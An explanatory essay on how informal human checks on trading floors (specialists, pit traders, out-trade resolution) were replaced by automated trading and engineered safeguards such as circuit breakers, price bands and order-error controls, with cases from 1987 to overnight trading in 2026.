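# Informal Human Oversight in Automated Decisions: What Trading Floors Did and What Replaced Them

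## How trading floors worked and how they were automated

Informal human oversight is the checking and steadying that people do while doing some other job. For example, a clerk might ask why a figure looks so large, or a colleague might suggest waiting an hour, though no rule requires either of them to speak up. An organisation that automates a process tends to carry over the written steps, and it may lose the unwritten checks when the staff leave. This risk now matters for government benefits, where software has taken over decisions that caseworkers used to make, and for work that companies give to AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal and use software tools to carry out the steps themselves.

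Trading floors are among the best-documented cases of informal human oversight. For more than a century, people traded shares and futures there by open outcry, using their voices and hand signals in one crowded place. (A future is a standard contract to buy a set quantity of something at a set price on a set date.) Sociologists and anthropologists studied the floors while they were still busy, and some floors closed on known dates, so we can compare trading before and after they closed. Pardo-Guerra writes in *Markets in Milliseconds* that most floors disappeared within about thirty years, starting in the early 1980s.

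### One order, two routes

A fund manager who holds a large portfolio of shares and fears a fall in prices might sell S&P 500 futures. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large American companies, so the seller gains when the index drops, and the gain offsets the loss on the shares. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), a history of automation at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME, or "the Merc"), describes how such an order travelled in the mid-1990s and in 2010.

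In the mid-1990s the manager telephoned a firm that belonged to the exchange. Staff in the firm's booth at the side of the trading floor passed the order to a broker in the S&P 500 pit by wireless headset, by hand signal, or on a slip of paper that a runner carried across. The broker shouted or signalled the order to the hundreds of traders on the steps of the pit, and those who wanted to deal caught the broker's eye and shouted or signalled back.

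Several people could have questioned the order on its way. Whoever answered the telephone could ask the manager to repeat the quantity. The broker could send back a slip with an improbable price. The traders in the pit could see which broker was selling, hear how urgently, and decide to wait. A runner had less information to judge by. MacKenzie describes the route but does not count how often anyone along it objected, so his account shows only that checks were possible. The same people could also introduce errors. Leo Melamed, who led the push to automate the Merc, told MacKenzie that he changed his mind about computers in 1986 while watching runners rush orders to the pit and drop some of them on the floor.

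At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, minutes before the price collapse that traders call the Flash Crash, a fund manager in Kansas City set a trading algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Minis, a smaller, electronic version of the same contract. Each corresponded to about $50,000 of shares, or roughly $3.75 billion in total. The manager chose the algorithm's settings, and the program sent its orders by fibre-optic cable to Globex, the Merc's electronic trading system, where servers called matching engines pair buyers with sellers. Most of the trading on Globex came from other firms' programs, and some came from people with a keyboard and mouse, who saw prices and quantities on their screens but no names. Staff at the trading firms could switch off their own programs, and some did so that afternoon. But nobody between the manager and the trade had the job of handling this order. Anyone who wanted to question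 its size had to do so before 2:32 or write a limit into the software beforehand.

A matching engine keeps waiting orders in a list called the order book. Suppose the highest price any buyer in the book will pay for a share is $20.00 and the lowest price any seller will accept is $20.02. The two-cent gap is the spread, a basic measure of trading cost, since someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents. Liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell a given amount quickly without moving the price much. If only 100 shares are on sale at $20.02 and the next seller wants $20.30, the market is illiquid for someone buying 10,000 shares, even though the spread is only two cents.

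### The pit and the specialist's post

American floors came in two main kinds. One was the futures pit, a round or octagonal amphitheatre with stepped sides that let as many people as possible see and hear one another. Brokers in the pit carried out customers' orders. The locals stood around them and traded with their own money, often by buying at the going bid and selling moments later at the slightly higher offer. Clerks and runners linked the pit to the telephones. Two thousand people crowded into the Merc's pit for Eurodollar futures (contracts on interest rates) on some days in 2000.

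The same people traded in the same pit year after year. They made large deals with a shout or a glance and had to trust that the other side would not deny them once the price had moved. Morrison (2015), who interviewed former floor traders for the futures industry's trade association, quotes one who could recognise who was bidding by their voice from across the pit. A broker brought the locals profitable business and, in return, could sometimes call on them to take a trade he urgently needed to complete.

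The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) organised its floor around specialists and assigned each stock to one of them. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) reports on visits to that floor from 2003 onwards. An investor called a brokerage firm, which relayed the order to its floor broker, the person who carried out clients' orders on the floor. The floor broker then walked to the specialist's post. There the specialist ran call auctions, which collect orders and execute them together at one price, while a clerk typed the prices into a terminal. The specialist also bought and sold for his own account to smooth out gaps between supply and demand.

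A specialist running a call auction had to manage the brokers. One former specialist acted out a case for the researchers in which three brokers each want to sell 200,000 shares at once. He tells them to calm down, asks each in turn what he has to do, and shows a bid for only 100 shares at $20. If someone takes it, he shows a bid for 100 at $19 and asks whether they want to go on or wait while he looks for buyers. This made sellers stop and talk when they might otherwise have undercut one another until the price was very low.

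In 2003, the NYSE already matched orders of under 1,000 shares by computer, without a person handling them. Specialists routinely froze that system while they ran an auction. They said nobody can hold an auction while the price keeps moving, but regulators treated the freezing as an abuse.

### Written duties and unwritten help

People perform an informal oversight function when they steady, check or restrain a process as a by-product of doing their jobs, without anyone having specified this as a control. An engineered safeguard, by contrast, is a control written into rules or software, such as a price limit, an order-size check or an automatic halt.

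By this definition, much of what specialists did was formal. The exchange's rules gave them "affirmative obligations", including keeping a fair and orderly market, and "negative obligations" that limited trading ahead of their own customers. A specialist who bought while everyone else was selling was carrying out a written duty, but a broker who remarked that an order looked odd was not.

Beunza and Millo observed a small example of unwritten oversight. A floor broker they call Stefano brought a large buy order to the post of a specialist they call Ryan and described it before handing it over. Ryan answered, "I think it's a little heavy," meaning that many other buy orders were waiting and that Stefano might do better to come back later. People on the floor called this "giving looks". Ryan was doing a favour for someone he had worked with fifteen years earlier, and attracting business without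 revealing the orders he already held. As a side effect, he kept a large buy order out of a market already weighted toward buying.

Most functions on the floor mixed formal rules with informal practice. The rules required the specialist to hold the auction, but no rule described how to calm three frightened sellers. The exchange had formal tools, such as appointing Floor Governors and steering new company listings towards specialists who followed the norms, but the reward Ryan chose to recount was a Governor telling him he had made a good trade. He had given every order the same price, losing money on twelve in a row and making some on the last. Someone automating the floor from its rulebook would miss this kind of praise, though they would find the specialist's obligations. Even those could be lost in the change. The high-frequency trading firms that later took over much of the specialists'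 work, using fast programs to post bids and offers all day, had no duty to keep prices moving smoothly.

Exchanges occasionally wrote a custom of the floor into their software. MacKenzie gives the example of the Eurodollar pit, where prices moved slowly and brokers tended to divide a large order among all the traders quoting the same price. Globex at first filled orders at the same price strictly in order of arrival. Traders then found that one firm could post an order for 20,000 or 50,000 contracts, leave it there all day, and shut out everyone behind it. The exchange changed the rule only after this problem appeared, about a year after Eurodollar trading began moving to the screen. It now divided each incoming order in proportion to the size of the orders waiting at that price. If trader A bid for forty contracts, trader B later bid for twenty at the same price, and someone offered thirty,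 A would get all thirty under the time rule. Under the proportional rule, A would get twenty and B ten. The exchange later added another custom from the pit, which let the first trader to improve on the going price trade in full before the sharing started. MacKenzie's interviewees disagree on whether the move to sharing was meant to imitate the pit or just to fix a practical problem.

### Why exchanges automated

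Customers had good reasons to want trading floors replaced. The economists Domowitz and Steil, whom Pardo-Guerra quotes, wrote in 1999 that cost was "undoubtedly the most significant factor" in the spread of automated trading. A customer on an electronic market no longer had to pay a broker just to bring an order to the pit.

A trader's location and height also mattered. Chicago's pits were open when it was evening or night in East Asia, and the Merc began work on Globex largely because it feared that Asian traders would send their business to London. On the floor, tall traders were easier to see, and the Merc eventually limited the height of platform heels because people were falling off them and getting hurt.

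Investors also distrusted insiders. Angel, Harris and Spatt (2010), in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, explain that an investor with a large order fears others will learn of it, since they can buy first and push up the price. Floor brokers were supposed to keep such orders quiet, but many investors believed that at best the brokers "simply cannot keep a straight face", and at worst tipped off their friends. In Chicago, groups of brokers who pooled their fees were suspected of steering good orders to one another. An undercover FBI operation there led to the indictment of 45 traders and a clerk in 1989.

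That distrust shaped the design of the new systems. In March 1989 the Merc's rival, the Chicago Board of Trade, announced Aurora, a system that would have shown the pit on screen and let users click on the icon of the trader they wanted to deal with. The Board dropped it because data links could not yet carry the pictures around the world. The Merc's system, Globex, showed anonymous prices and served whoever came first. The Merc's systems chief told MacKenzie that the Board's people "wanted to pick their brother-in-law", which his side wanted to avoid. Anonymity prevented that favouritism, but it also meant that traders could no longer notice when a seller sounded desperate.

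A more basic disagreement was about whether talk on the floor helped produce fair prices. Floor members thought it did. Harris, chief economist of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it drew up its main rule on the subject, told Beunza and Millo that, apart from some difficulties over who gets to see an order, trading "would just be a database problem". If that is right, the talk is mostly overhead or favouritism. Neither side was disinterested. The floor members' income depended on the floor, and Knight Capital, a trading firm, commissioned the report that Harris wrote with Angel and Spatt.

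### From Globex to the closure of the pits

The Merc's members approved Globex in October 1987, on condition that it would never trade the same products as the pits while the pits were open. It started in 1992, ran only at night, and did little business. In September 1997 the exchange got round the condition by introducing the E-Mini, which was a fifth of the size of the pit's S&P 500 contract. The exchange's lawyer argued that this made it a different product. The exchange put more than a hundred Globex terminals on a structure overlooking the pit, so that traders could profit from any gap between the two contracts' prices. Volume on the screen soon began to overtake volume in the pit.

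Events in Europe then frightened the holdouts. Within a few months in the late 1990s, an all-electronic exchange in Frankfurt took nearly the whole market in German government bond futures from LIFFE, the London futures exchange, which still used pits. MATIF, the futures exchange in Paris, went electronic in 1998, and LIFFE followed in 1999–2000. In January 1999 the Merc's members voted to let all their futures trade electronically at any hour. The Eurodollar pit still kept going until 2004, when LIFFE announced plans to compete for its business electronically. The Merc's leaders threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of its trading moved to Globex, and the traders left faster than the leaders had expected.

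The law pushed the NYSE to automate. An older rule had barred American trading venues from dealing at a worse price than another exchange was quoting. An electronic venue that saw a better price on the NYSE floor had to send an order there and wait for a reply, often for more than 15 seconds. Angel and colleagues point out that this delay protected the floor from faster competitors. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation National Market System (Regulation NMS), which limited the rule's protection to quotes that a computer could trade against immediately. From 2007 the NYSE had to answer an incoming order within a second, but a specialist could need 30 seconds for a call auction. The exchange tried two designs that combined machines with a staffed floor, and in the second it renamed the specialist the designated market maker (DMM). The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from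 80 percent in January 2003 to about 26 percent in December 2009.

Pardo-Guerra doubts that any single motive, even cost, explains the whole change. In his account of the British and American stock markets, technicians and middle managers built automation piece by piece over decades, and "it just sort of happened". The change looks more deliberate at the futures exchanges, given the votes and ultimatums in Chicago. But his account would help to explain why unwritten checks could disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, since no single meeting ever covered the whole floor.

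The last closures were largely symbolic. IntercontinentalExchange shut its New York floors, where orange juice, cocoa, coffee and cotton were once traded, in October 2012, according to Fortune (2016). CME closed most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York in July 2015, when open outcry made up only 1 percent of volume, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chicago futures pits closing bell rings for last time*. The pit for S&P 500 futures and most of the options pits stayed open, as WatersTechnology's *CME to Halt Most Open Outcry Futures Trading by July* had reported they would. (An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price.) For the biggest contracts, July 2015 is about a decade too late as the date when people left the futures market. The change was more abrupt in London, where LIFFE switched overnight, according to a trader who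 was there and spoke to Morrison.

CME shut its remaining Chicago pits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. AgWeb's *CME to Permanently Close Most Physical Trading Pits* reported that CME decided the following year to keep them all closed except the Eurodollar options pit, which had already reopened. Some grain traders regretted the decision. In the Star Tribune's *Death of Chicago's grain options pits hits traders as crop prices soar*, one said that in a turbulent market "you need a human being sometimes" to quote a price.

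### The floors that remain

Open outcry survives in a few places. The busiest is the Chicago floor of Cboe, an options exchange, which was still in use in December 2026, according to Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience with Opening of New Customer Experience* (2026). More than 300 brokers, market makers and other staff work there, according to a 2026 company release on Mondo Visione, and they combine open outcry with electronic trading. Cboe put the floor's volume at over a million options contracts a day in May 2025. The NYSE kept a staffed floor when it automated. Dealers at the London Metal Exchange were still shouting prices across a ring of leather benches in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, although most of that exchange's trading had moved to screens.

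When Cboe opened its present trading floor in 2022, its chief operating officer said customers especially valued open outcry for larger, more complex orders. He was describing a product his company sells, but his claim is consistent with what the finance professor Thierry Foucault told Fortune. Foucault said floors have sometimes lasted for good reason in highly specialised markets, where only a small number of people know the business. He still expects them to lose out eventually to electronic trading, which is cheaper and more liquid.

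## Steadying prices: from market makers' duties to circuit breakers

A specialist on the New York Stock Exchange could steady a falling price by buying while others sold, or by slowing the sellers down. The designated market maker, who replaced the specialist, still has a much lighter duty to buy when others are selling and sell when others are buying. To slow a rush of sellers, exchanges now rely mainly on circuit breakers, rules that stop or limit trading when prices move too far.

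### What specialists owed and what they received

The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to a Proposed Rule Change* (2008), which approved the end of the specialist system, describes the specialist's two obligations. Under the affirmative obligation, a specialist had to trade for his own account to help keep the market fair and orderly, "so far as practicable". In practice this meant keeping each price close to the last one, with enough shares on offer nearby that an ordinary order would not move the price far. Under the negative obligation, he had to limit his own trading to what that job reasonably required. He also had to give way to customers. If a customer was bidding $20 for 500 shares and someone sold 500 at $20, the customer got them, even if the specialist wanted them too.

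In return, he was the only specialist in his stock. He oversaw the execution of every order in it and knew about waiting orders that other traders could not see. After the NYSE's computers took over most of the matching in 2006, the exchange programmed them to show him each incoming order before anyone else. This information made the affirmative obligation less risky, because he could buy more safely when he knew that large buy orders were waiting just below the current price. It also gave him a chance to cheat by trading ahead of his customers, which the negative obligation was meant to limit.

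To check on specialists, the exchange calculated each day how far each stock's price should move over a given volume of trading. Its surveillance staff looked for specialists who repeatedly let prices jump further.

Slowing trading down depended much more on personal skill. When the former specialist acted out a call auction for Beunza and Millo, he told three frightened sellers to calm down. Waiting improved their chances of finding a buyer, since one who is not at the post at 10:00 may be there at 10:05. Another specialist described the technique as "slowing the transacting, preserving the flow". Gathering the orders also removed the reward for rushing, since everyone in a call auction gets the same price.

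Slowing the sellers was also cheap. The first bid in that example put only $2,000 at risk, while buying everything the three brokers had for sale at the same price would have cost $12 million.

### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 percent. The largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was little more than half as large. The exchange floors were fully staffed, so the day was a severe test of what people there could do. President Reagan appointed a commission under Nicholas Brady to investigate, and its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) draws on the exchanges' own trading records.

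Much of the selling came from portfolio insurers, firms that protected large funds by following a formula that made them sell more as prices fell. Three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares that Monday, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The NYSE's specialists together bought just under $486 million. They bought heavily in the first hour and a half, at significant cost. In the last hour, when the Dow fell 11.2 percent, most still seem to have been buying, but much less. On Tuesday they sold over $450 million, nearly as much as they had bought the day before.

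These totals combine specialists who behaved very differently. The task force examined 31 stocks in detail and judged whether each specialist had traded against the market's direction or with it, giving credit for attempts that failed. On Monday 18 traded against the market, 8 traded with it, and 5 took only small positions. On Tuesday 12 traded against it and 12 with it. The report calls the performance of many specialists good and that of some "poor by any standard".

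Some specialists may have run out of money after the opening. Others had money left but declined to spend it on what must have looked hopeless, which the task force found understandable. The exchange had last changed its capital requirements for specialists in 1977, when it lowered them. The task force doubted that any realistic amount of capital would have been enough.

Many specialists did not open their stocks at all during the first hour on Monday, according to *10 Years After*, a later review of the crash and the regulation that followed. This was their usual way of slowing the market down, used on a huge scale. The published stock indexes kept using Friday's closing prices for the unopened stocks, so they were out of date just when traders in Chicago needed them to judge the price of futures.

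The wait did not reliably produce a sensible price either. Two large stocks opened at about 10:30 on Monday, down 17 and 19 percent. Within an hour they had risen 13 and 16 percent, although the Dow fell 1.4 percent. On Tuesday four stocks in a sample of 50 opened more than 25 percent up, and by 11:30 they had fallen an average of 15 percent. Investors who traded at those openings got very poor prices, though nobody knows what prices they would have got if the specialists had opened on time.

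The locals in the S&P 500 futures pit had no duty to steady prices. On Monday they bought 48,487 contracts, nearly a third of the day's volume, but sold almost as many. Their net purchases came to 1,743 contracts, worth $221 million, or about 1 percent of volume. They did most of this net buying while prices were falling and stopped at about 2:30 p.m., around the time the specialists also became unwilling to buy. This was informal oversight in the strict sense, since the locals cushioned the fall slightly while trying to make money for themselves.

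The third group, dealers in NASDAQ stocks, worked by telephone and computer from their own offices. Some of them stopped answering the phone. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms could not tell how many, because other dealers were willing to trade but had more calls than they could take. An engineered safeguard added to the overload. To protect dealers from trading at faulty prices, NASDAQ's automatic system for small orders, and similar systems at large firms, shut down for a stock whenever its best offer was no longer above its best bid. For the 50 largest NASDAQ stocks, these systems were down for an average of 43 percent of Monday and 53 percent of Tuesday, and many of their orders went to the telephones instead.

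A staffed floor did not prevent the 1987 crash, the worst one-day fall in the Dow's history, which is evidence against the view that traders' presence alone keeps markets calm. The crash is weaker evidence about ordinary days. The market had fallen a good deal on heavy volume from Wednesday to Friday of the week before, and the task force found that trading remained orderly.

### The designated market maker's lighter duties

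When the NYSE replaced specialists with designated market makers (DMMs) in 2008, it took away their advance look at incoming orders. It also dropped the negative obligation, so a DMM could share trades with customers at the same price instead of giving way to them. The exchange argued that DMMs needed this freedom to manage their risks.

A DMM's main measurable duty became having a bid or an offer at the best price in the country for a minimum percentage of the trading day. The exchange raised these percentages in 2009. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Enhancements to Its Designated Market Maker Program* (2023) lists the minimum as 15 percent for stocks that trade fewer than a million shares a day, 10 percent for busier stocks, and 25 percent for exchange-traded products, such as funds that trade like shares. In a trading day of six and a half hours, 15 percent is just under an hour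 and 10 percent is 39 minutes.

The exchange's 2008 plan averaged a DMM's time at the best price over a calendar month, so a DMM could meet the target on quiet days and stay away from the best price throughout a crash. The rule still contains the old general duty to keep an orderly market, which includes trading for the DMM's own account when supply and demand are out of balance. But that duty applies only as far as is "reasonably practicable", a limit that left specialists a lot of discretion in 1987.

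Other parts of the rule restrain the DMM's own trading. If a DMM pushes up a share price by buying 10,000 shares at once, and this is more than half of what sellers were showing, the DMM must immediately offer shares for sale near that price. In the last ten minutes of the day, a DMM generally may not buy at a price that sets a new high for the day or sell at one that sets a new low.

The rule also makes the DMM responsible for maintaining order among the floor brokers at the post. This is about as close as the rulebook comes to the specialist telling sellers to calm down. The duty now has less to apply to because, since 2021, floor brokers have had to enter their orders for the closing auction electronically. In 2023 the exchange proposed removing the DMMs' remaining access to private order information during the trading day, along with the ten-minute restriction. It withdrew the proposal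 the following year, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2024).

Even a light duty seems to help in normal conditions. *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2017) tested this using a rule that raises the minimum from 10 to 15 percent when a stock's average daily volume in the previous month falls below a million shares. Stocks just above and just below that line are much alike, so any sharp difference between them probably comes from the duty. In the 756 stocks that crossed the line between September 2009 and December 2013, spreads were narrower and more shares were available at the best prices under the stricter duty. The same test at half a million and one and a half million shares, where the duty does not change, showed no significant effect.

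The gains are surprising, because the rule sets no minimum number of shares and does not oblige a DMM to improve on anyone's price. Trading costs fell on other exchanges but not on the NYSE, and Bessembinder and colleagues infer that other firms quote more competitively when they expect the DMM to be present. Their results come from comparing months of mostly ordinary trading, so they do not show that a DMM would limit a crash.

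### Halting the whole market

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that markets should design trading halts in advance rather than leave them to "chaos and system failure", partly because unplanned halts had just occurred. On 19 October, investors sent orders for 396 million shares into the NYSE's electronic order system, and the printers at the trading posts could not always keep up. The next day, the Merc stopped trading in S&P 500 futures after their price had fallen by a quarter in about two hours. Jammed telephones also prevented some trades.

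It gives three reasons. First, a halt gives firms time to settle up and show that they can pay. Their ability to pay had been a serious worry on the Monday, when the clearinghouses for futures and options, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, required their members to deposit $3 billion. Second, a halt gives bargain hunters time to work out what shares are worth. Portfolio insurers don't need that time because they sell by formula. Third, a published limit makes it clear to large investors that they cannot always sell everything at once, which portfolio insurers had based their whole strategy on being able to do.

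The task force wanted halts to cover shares, futures and options together, because stopping one market can make another worse. Normally, when futures are cheap compared with the shares in the index, some traders buy the futures and sell the shares until the gap closes. When the NYSE's order system jammed, they could no longer sell the shares quickly, so they stopped buying futures. Futures prices fell further, which discouraged people from buying shares.

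American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in October 1988. Since 2013, the halts have depended on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only a 20 percent fall stops trading.

CME halts trading in its stock-index futures when the share market halts, as the task force recommended. It also limits how far these futures can move overnight. CME uses a much shorter pause for stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. A specialist would have had to notice this chain of sales himself. CME's software detects when a chain would move the price too far, and stops matching orders for a few seconds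 so that other traders can respond.

### Limits for single stocks

A market-wide halt does nothing for one company whose shares collapse on a calm day. After the Flash Crash of 2010, American exchanges agreed on a further rule called limit up-limit down, which sets a moving range of permitted prices for each stock:

Lower band = reference price × (1 − *p*)

Upper band = reference price × (1 + *p*)

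Nasdaq's *Limit Up-Limit Down* explains that the reference price is the average price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the percentage *p* is 5 percent in Tier 1, which includes stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000, and 10 percent in Tier 2, which covers most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and the Tier 1 bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $40 has bands at $38 and $42. (In Tier 2 they would be $36 and $44.) If sellers push the best offer down to $38 and buyers do not take everything available there, the stock enters a "limit state". People can still trade at $38 or above, but no exchange may let them trade below it. If the limit state lasts 15 seconds, the listing exchange must pause trading, under the rule as set out in the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The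 pause lasts at least five minutes and normally ends with an auction. For NYSE-listed stocks, the DMM is responsible for that auction.

The rule brings back the specialist's sequence of stopping trading, collecting the orders and finding one price for all of them. But software now triggers the stop, using a percentage threshold and a timer, whereas the specialist judged when to stop from the faces and voices at his post.

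The bands also limit how fast a stock can fall, but not how far. If the $40 stock drifts down until its five-minute average is $39, the bands move to $37.05 and $40.95. A stock could lose half its value in a day this way without triggering a pause. The specialist's duty of price continuity allowed roughly the same thing, since he was supposed to smooth a fall, not prevent it.

The exchanges run the LULD Plan, and its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands. It also found that some stocks spend a significant part of the day in a "straddle state", in which the best bid or offer lies outside the bands but the conditions for a limit state are not met. The listing exchange may then pause trading but does not have to, so the decision still involves a person's judgement.

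### Do halts calm a market or hasten the selling?

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 fell about 5 percent, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but SEC staff later counted 1,278 limit up-limit down pauses that day in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With some of those shares paused or not yet open, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. This was a new form of the problem with uncoordinated halts that the task force had warned about. The exchanges later changed how paused stocks reopen.

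China's experience in January 2016 was worse. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell by 5 percent, and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day the rules applied. On 7 January it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed after the halt, the loss reached 7 percent in a couple of minutes. Regulators suspended the rules that night.

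The likely explanation is what economists call the magnet effect. Someone who plans to sell later today, and sees that the market may soon close, has a reason to sell now. If enough people do this, they cause the closure they feared. The short distance between China's two limits made the problem worse, since everyone knew during the first halt that another 2 percent fall would stop them from selling until the next day.

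In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam showed in theory that a trading halt can raise volatility by leading people to trade early. The evidence from real markets is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where each share had a daily price limit in each direction. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath studied pauses in the trading of single stocks in the United States. They found that pauses tended to break a price trend and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and spreads were higher afterwards.

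The American market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell to the 7 percent level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. It did not go on to reach 13 percent on any of those days, so the rapid second fall seen in China did not happen. It still closed 12 percent down on 16 March, but on 18 March it recovered to close 5 percent down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. Four days without a comparison group are too little evidence to be sure, but they suggest that the Chinese result came from the design of China's rules rather than from halts in general.

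A specialist's delays were probably less prone to the magnet effect, because he announced no threshold in advance that traders could race to beat. The drawback of his discretion was that customers could not know whether he would slow trading, or how well he would do it. People on the floor could also still try to get ahead of one another, as in 1987, when aggressive traders sold early because they guessed that the portfolio insurers would have to sell later.

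### Overnight trading

On 6 December 2026 several American exchanges began trading shares from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time (Hürriyet Daily News, *US stock markets launch overnight trading*, 2026). Together with the existing early and late sessions, this keeps the market open 23 hours a day on weekdays. Few people trade at night. Overnight trading made up 0.8 percent of total volume in the second quarter of 2026, when only brokers and private venues offered it (ABC News, *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday*, 2026). With so few orders waiting, a single large one can move the price a long way.

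The daytime protections do not simply carry over:

| Eastern Time | Limits on share prices across all exchanges |
|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Market-wide halts, and moving bands with automatic pauses |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | No bands |
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Fixed bands, usually 20 percent, with no automatic pauses |
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | No bands |

The night bands stay fixed until morning. They depend on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closed at $40 and then traded at $42 in the evening, its bands would be $32 and $50.40. For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from the price it is based on. For a stock at $2.50, the lower band would be below zero, so in effect the price can fall without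 limit.

The bands end at 4 a.m., and CTA, which distributes prices for NYSE-listed stocks, confirms that the daytime bands do not start until 9:30. The exchanges chose 4 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to the results many companies publish before the market opens. That reasoning makes sense, but the choice leaves five and a half hours without bands, when important news often arrives.

The market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500's movements during the day, and the SEC's order includes no overnight version. CME does limit overnight moves in S&P 500 futures to 7 percent, under a rule it set in 2020. On a bad night, the futures could therefore stop falling while the underlying shares still had much further to fall, and a gap could open between the two markets, much as it did in 1987.

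No designated market maker (DMM) is on duty at night either. The exchanges that Cboe lists as planning to open at night include NYSE Arca, an all-electronic exchange under the same ownership as the NYSE, but not the NYSE itself, where the DMMs work. If a stock reaches its price band, trading continues inside the band. The exchange that lists the stock may halt it, for instance because traders keep sending bids or offers outside the permitted range, and the stock then stays halted for the rest of the night session. The order does not specify how many such bids or offers must arrive, or for how long, before the exchange has to act.

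## Catching mistaken orders

A price band can limit the damage from a mistaken order, but it is better to catch the mistake before anyone trades on it. On a trading floor, the people who handled an order could question it. Software now does most of this checking, and it tests only for problems somebody anticipated.

### Out-trades

Traders in a pit could easily misunderstand each other. As MacKenzie explains, palms turned toward the body meant a bid to buy, and palms turned away meant an offer to sell. Upright fingers showed the quantity and sideways fingers the price. Traders usually gave only the last digit of a price, because everyone knew the rest. They recorded each deal on a ticket. They wrote in pencil until regulators demanded pens, a change that took the Merc eight months to negotiate.

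If the two sides' records disagreed, the traders had an out-trade. One might have written 50 contracts and the other 15, or both might have recorded themselves as the buyer. CME Group's *Outtrades, Errors and Mishandling of Orders* (2008) describes how members of the Merc and the Chicago Board of Trade had to resolve these. A trader who found an out-trade during the day had to tell the other side at once, and the two had to settle it immediately. After the close, the clearing firms, which processed the traders' deals, tried to reconcile the records. If they failed, they had to alert the trader in time to settle it before the next day's opening.

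The rule also decided whose record counted when the two traders could not agree. If a broker and a local disagreed about the price, they used the broker's record. If both were brokers or both were locals, they used the buyer's. If two locals disagreed about the quantity, they had to accept the larger quantity.

The customer did not pay for the mistake. Suppose a broker reported selling 50 S&P 500 futures at 1,300 and then found that nobody had recorded buying them. If he had to sell them again at 1,299, he owed the customer a cheque for the difference, which would be $12,500 at $250 per point for each contract. If the price had risen, the customer got the better price. The broker could also take the other side of the trade himself, in a special error account, and take any profit or loss. He then had to hold the position for at least ten minutes, which presumably made it harder to profit quickly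 from an invented error.

Brokers therefore had a good financial reason to repeat orders back and confirm their deals. They had less reason to question a customer's own mistake, because they owed nothing if they carried out the order correctly.

Neither CME Group nor MacKenzie gives a figure for how often out-trades happened, so it is hard to compare error rates in the pit and on the screen. Screen trading eliminated out-trades because the matching engine makes one record for both sides. Texas A&M's *Impact of closing the futures trading pits in chicago* (2013) lists precise matching among the advantages of electronic markets.

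Screen trading also removed the delay in getting orders to the pit. According to *Floor/Pit Based Exchanges*, a warning to customers from Interactive Brokers, an order usually took 30 to 60 seconds to arrive, and sometimes many minutes. This gave people on the floor time to query it. But cancellations were just as slow, so a customer who spotted his own mistake might not be able to cancel the order in time.

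### Mistakes that both sides record correctly

Comparing tickets cannot reveal an order that nobody meant to send. On 25 March 1992, the investment bank Salomon Brothers made an error with a customer's program order (an order to trade many stocks at once). According to USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992), a clerk allegedly sold 11 million shares when the customer wanted to sell $11 million worth. Those shares were worth several hundred million dollars, and the Dow fell more than 15 points, or about half a percent.

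The NYSE's floor was fully staffed that day, but each specialist would have seen only the part of the order in his own stocks. Somebody at Salomon who knew the customer was probably better placed to notice that the total was strange.

Firms kept making this kind of mistake after they moved to screens. In September 2004, a Morgan Stanley trader who meant to buy $10.8 million of shares entered an order for $10.8 billion, and the bank's order-routing system failed to stop it, according to *NYSE fines Morgan Stanley $300,000 for e-trading error and slams bank's procedures*. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo who meant to sell one share of J-Com, a recruitment company, for 610,000 yen instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The Tokyo Stock Exchange processed the order although the price was clearly wrong. PropertyCasualty360's *To Err Is Human* (2006) put Mizuho's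 loss at about 27 billion yen, then about $227 million.

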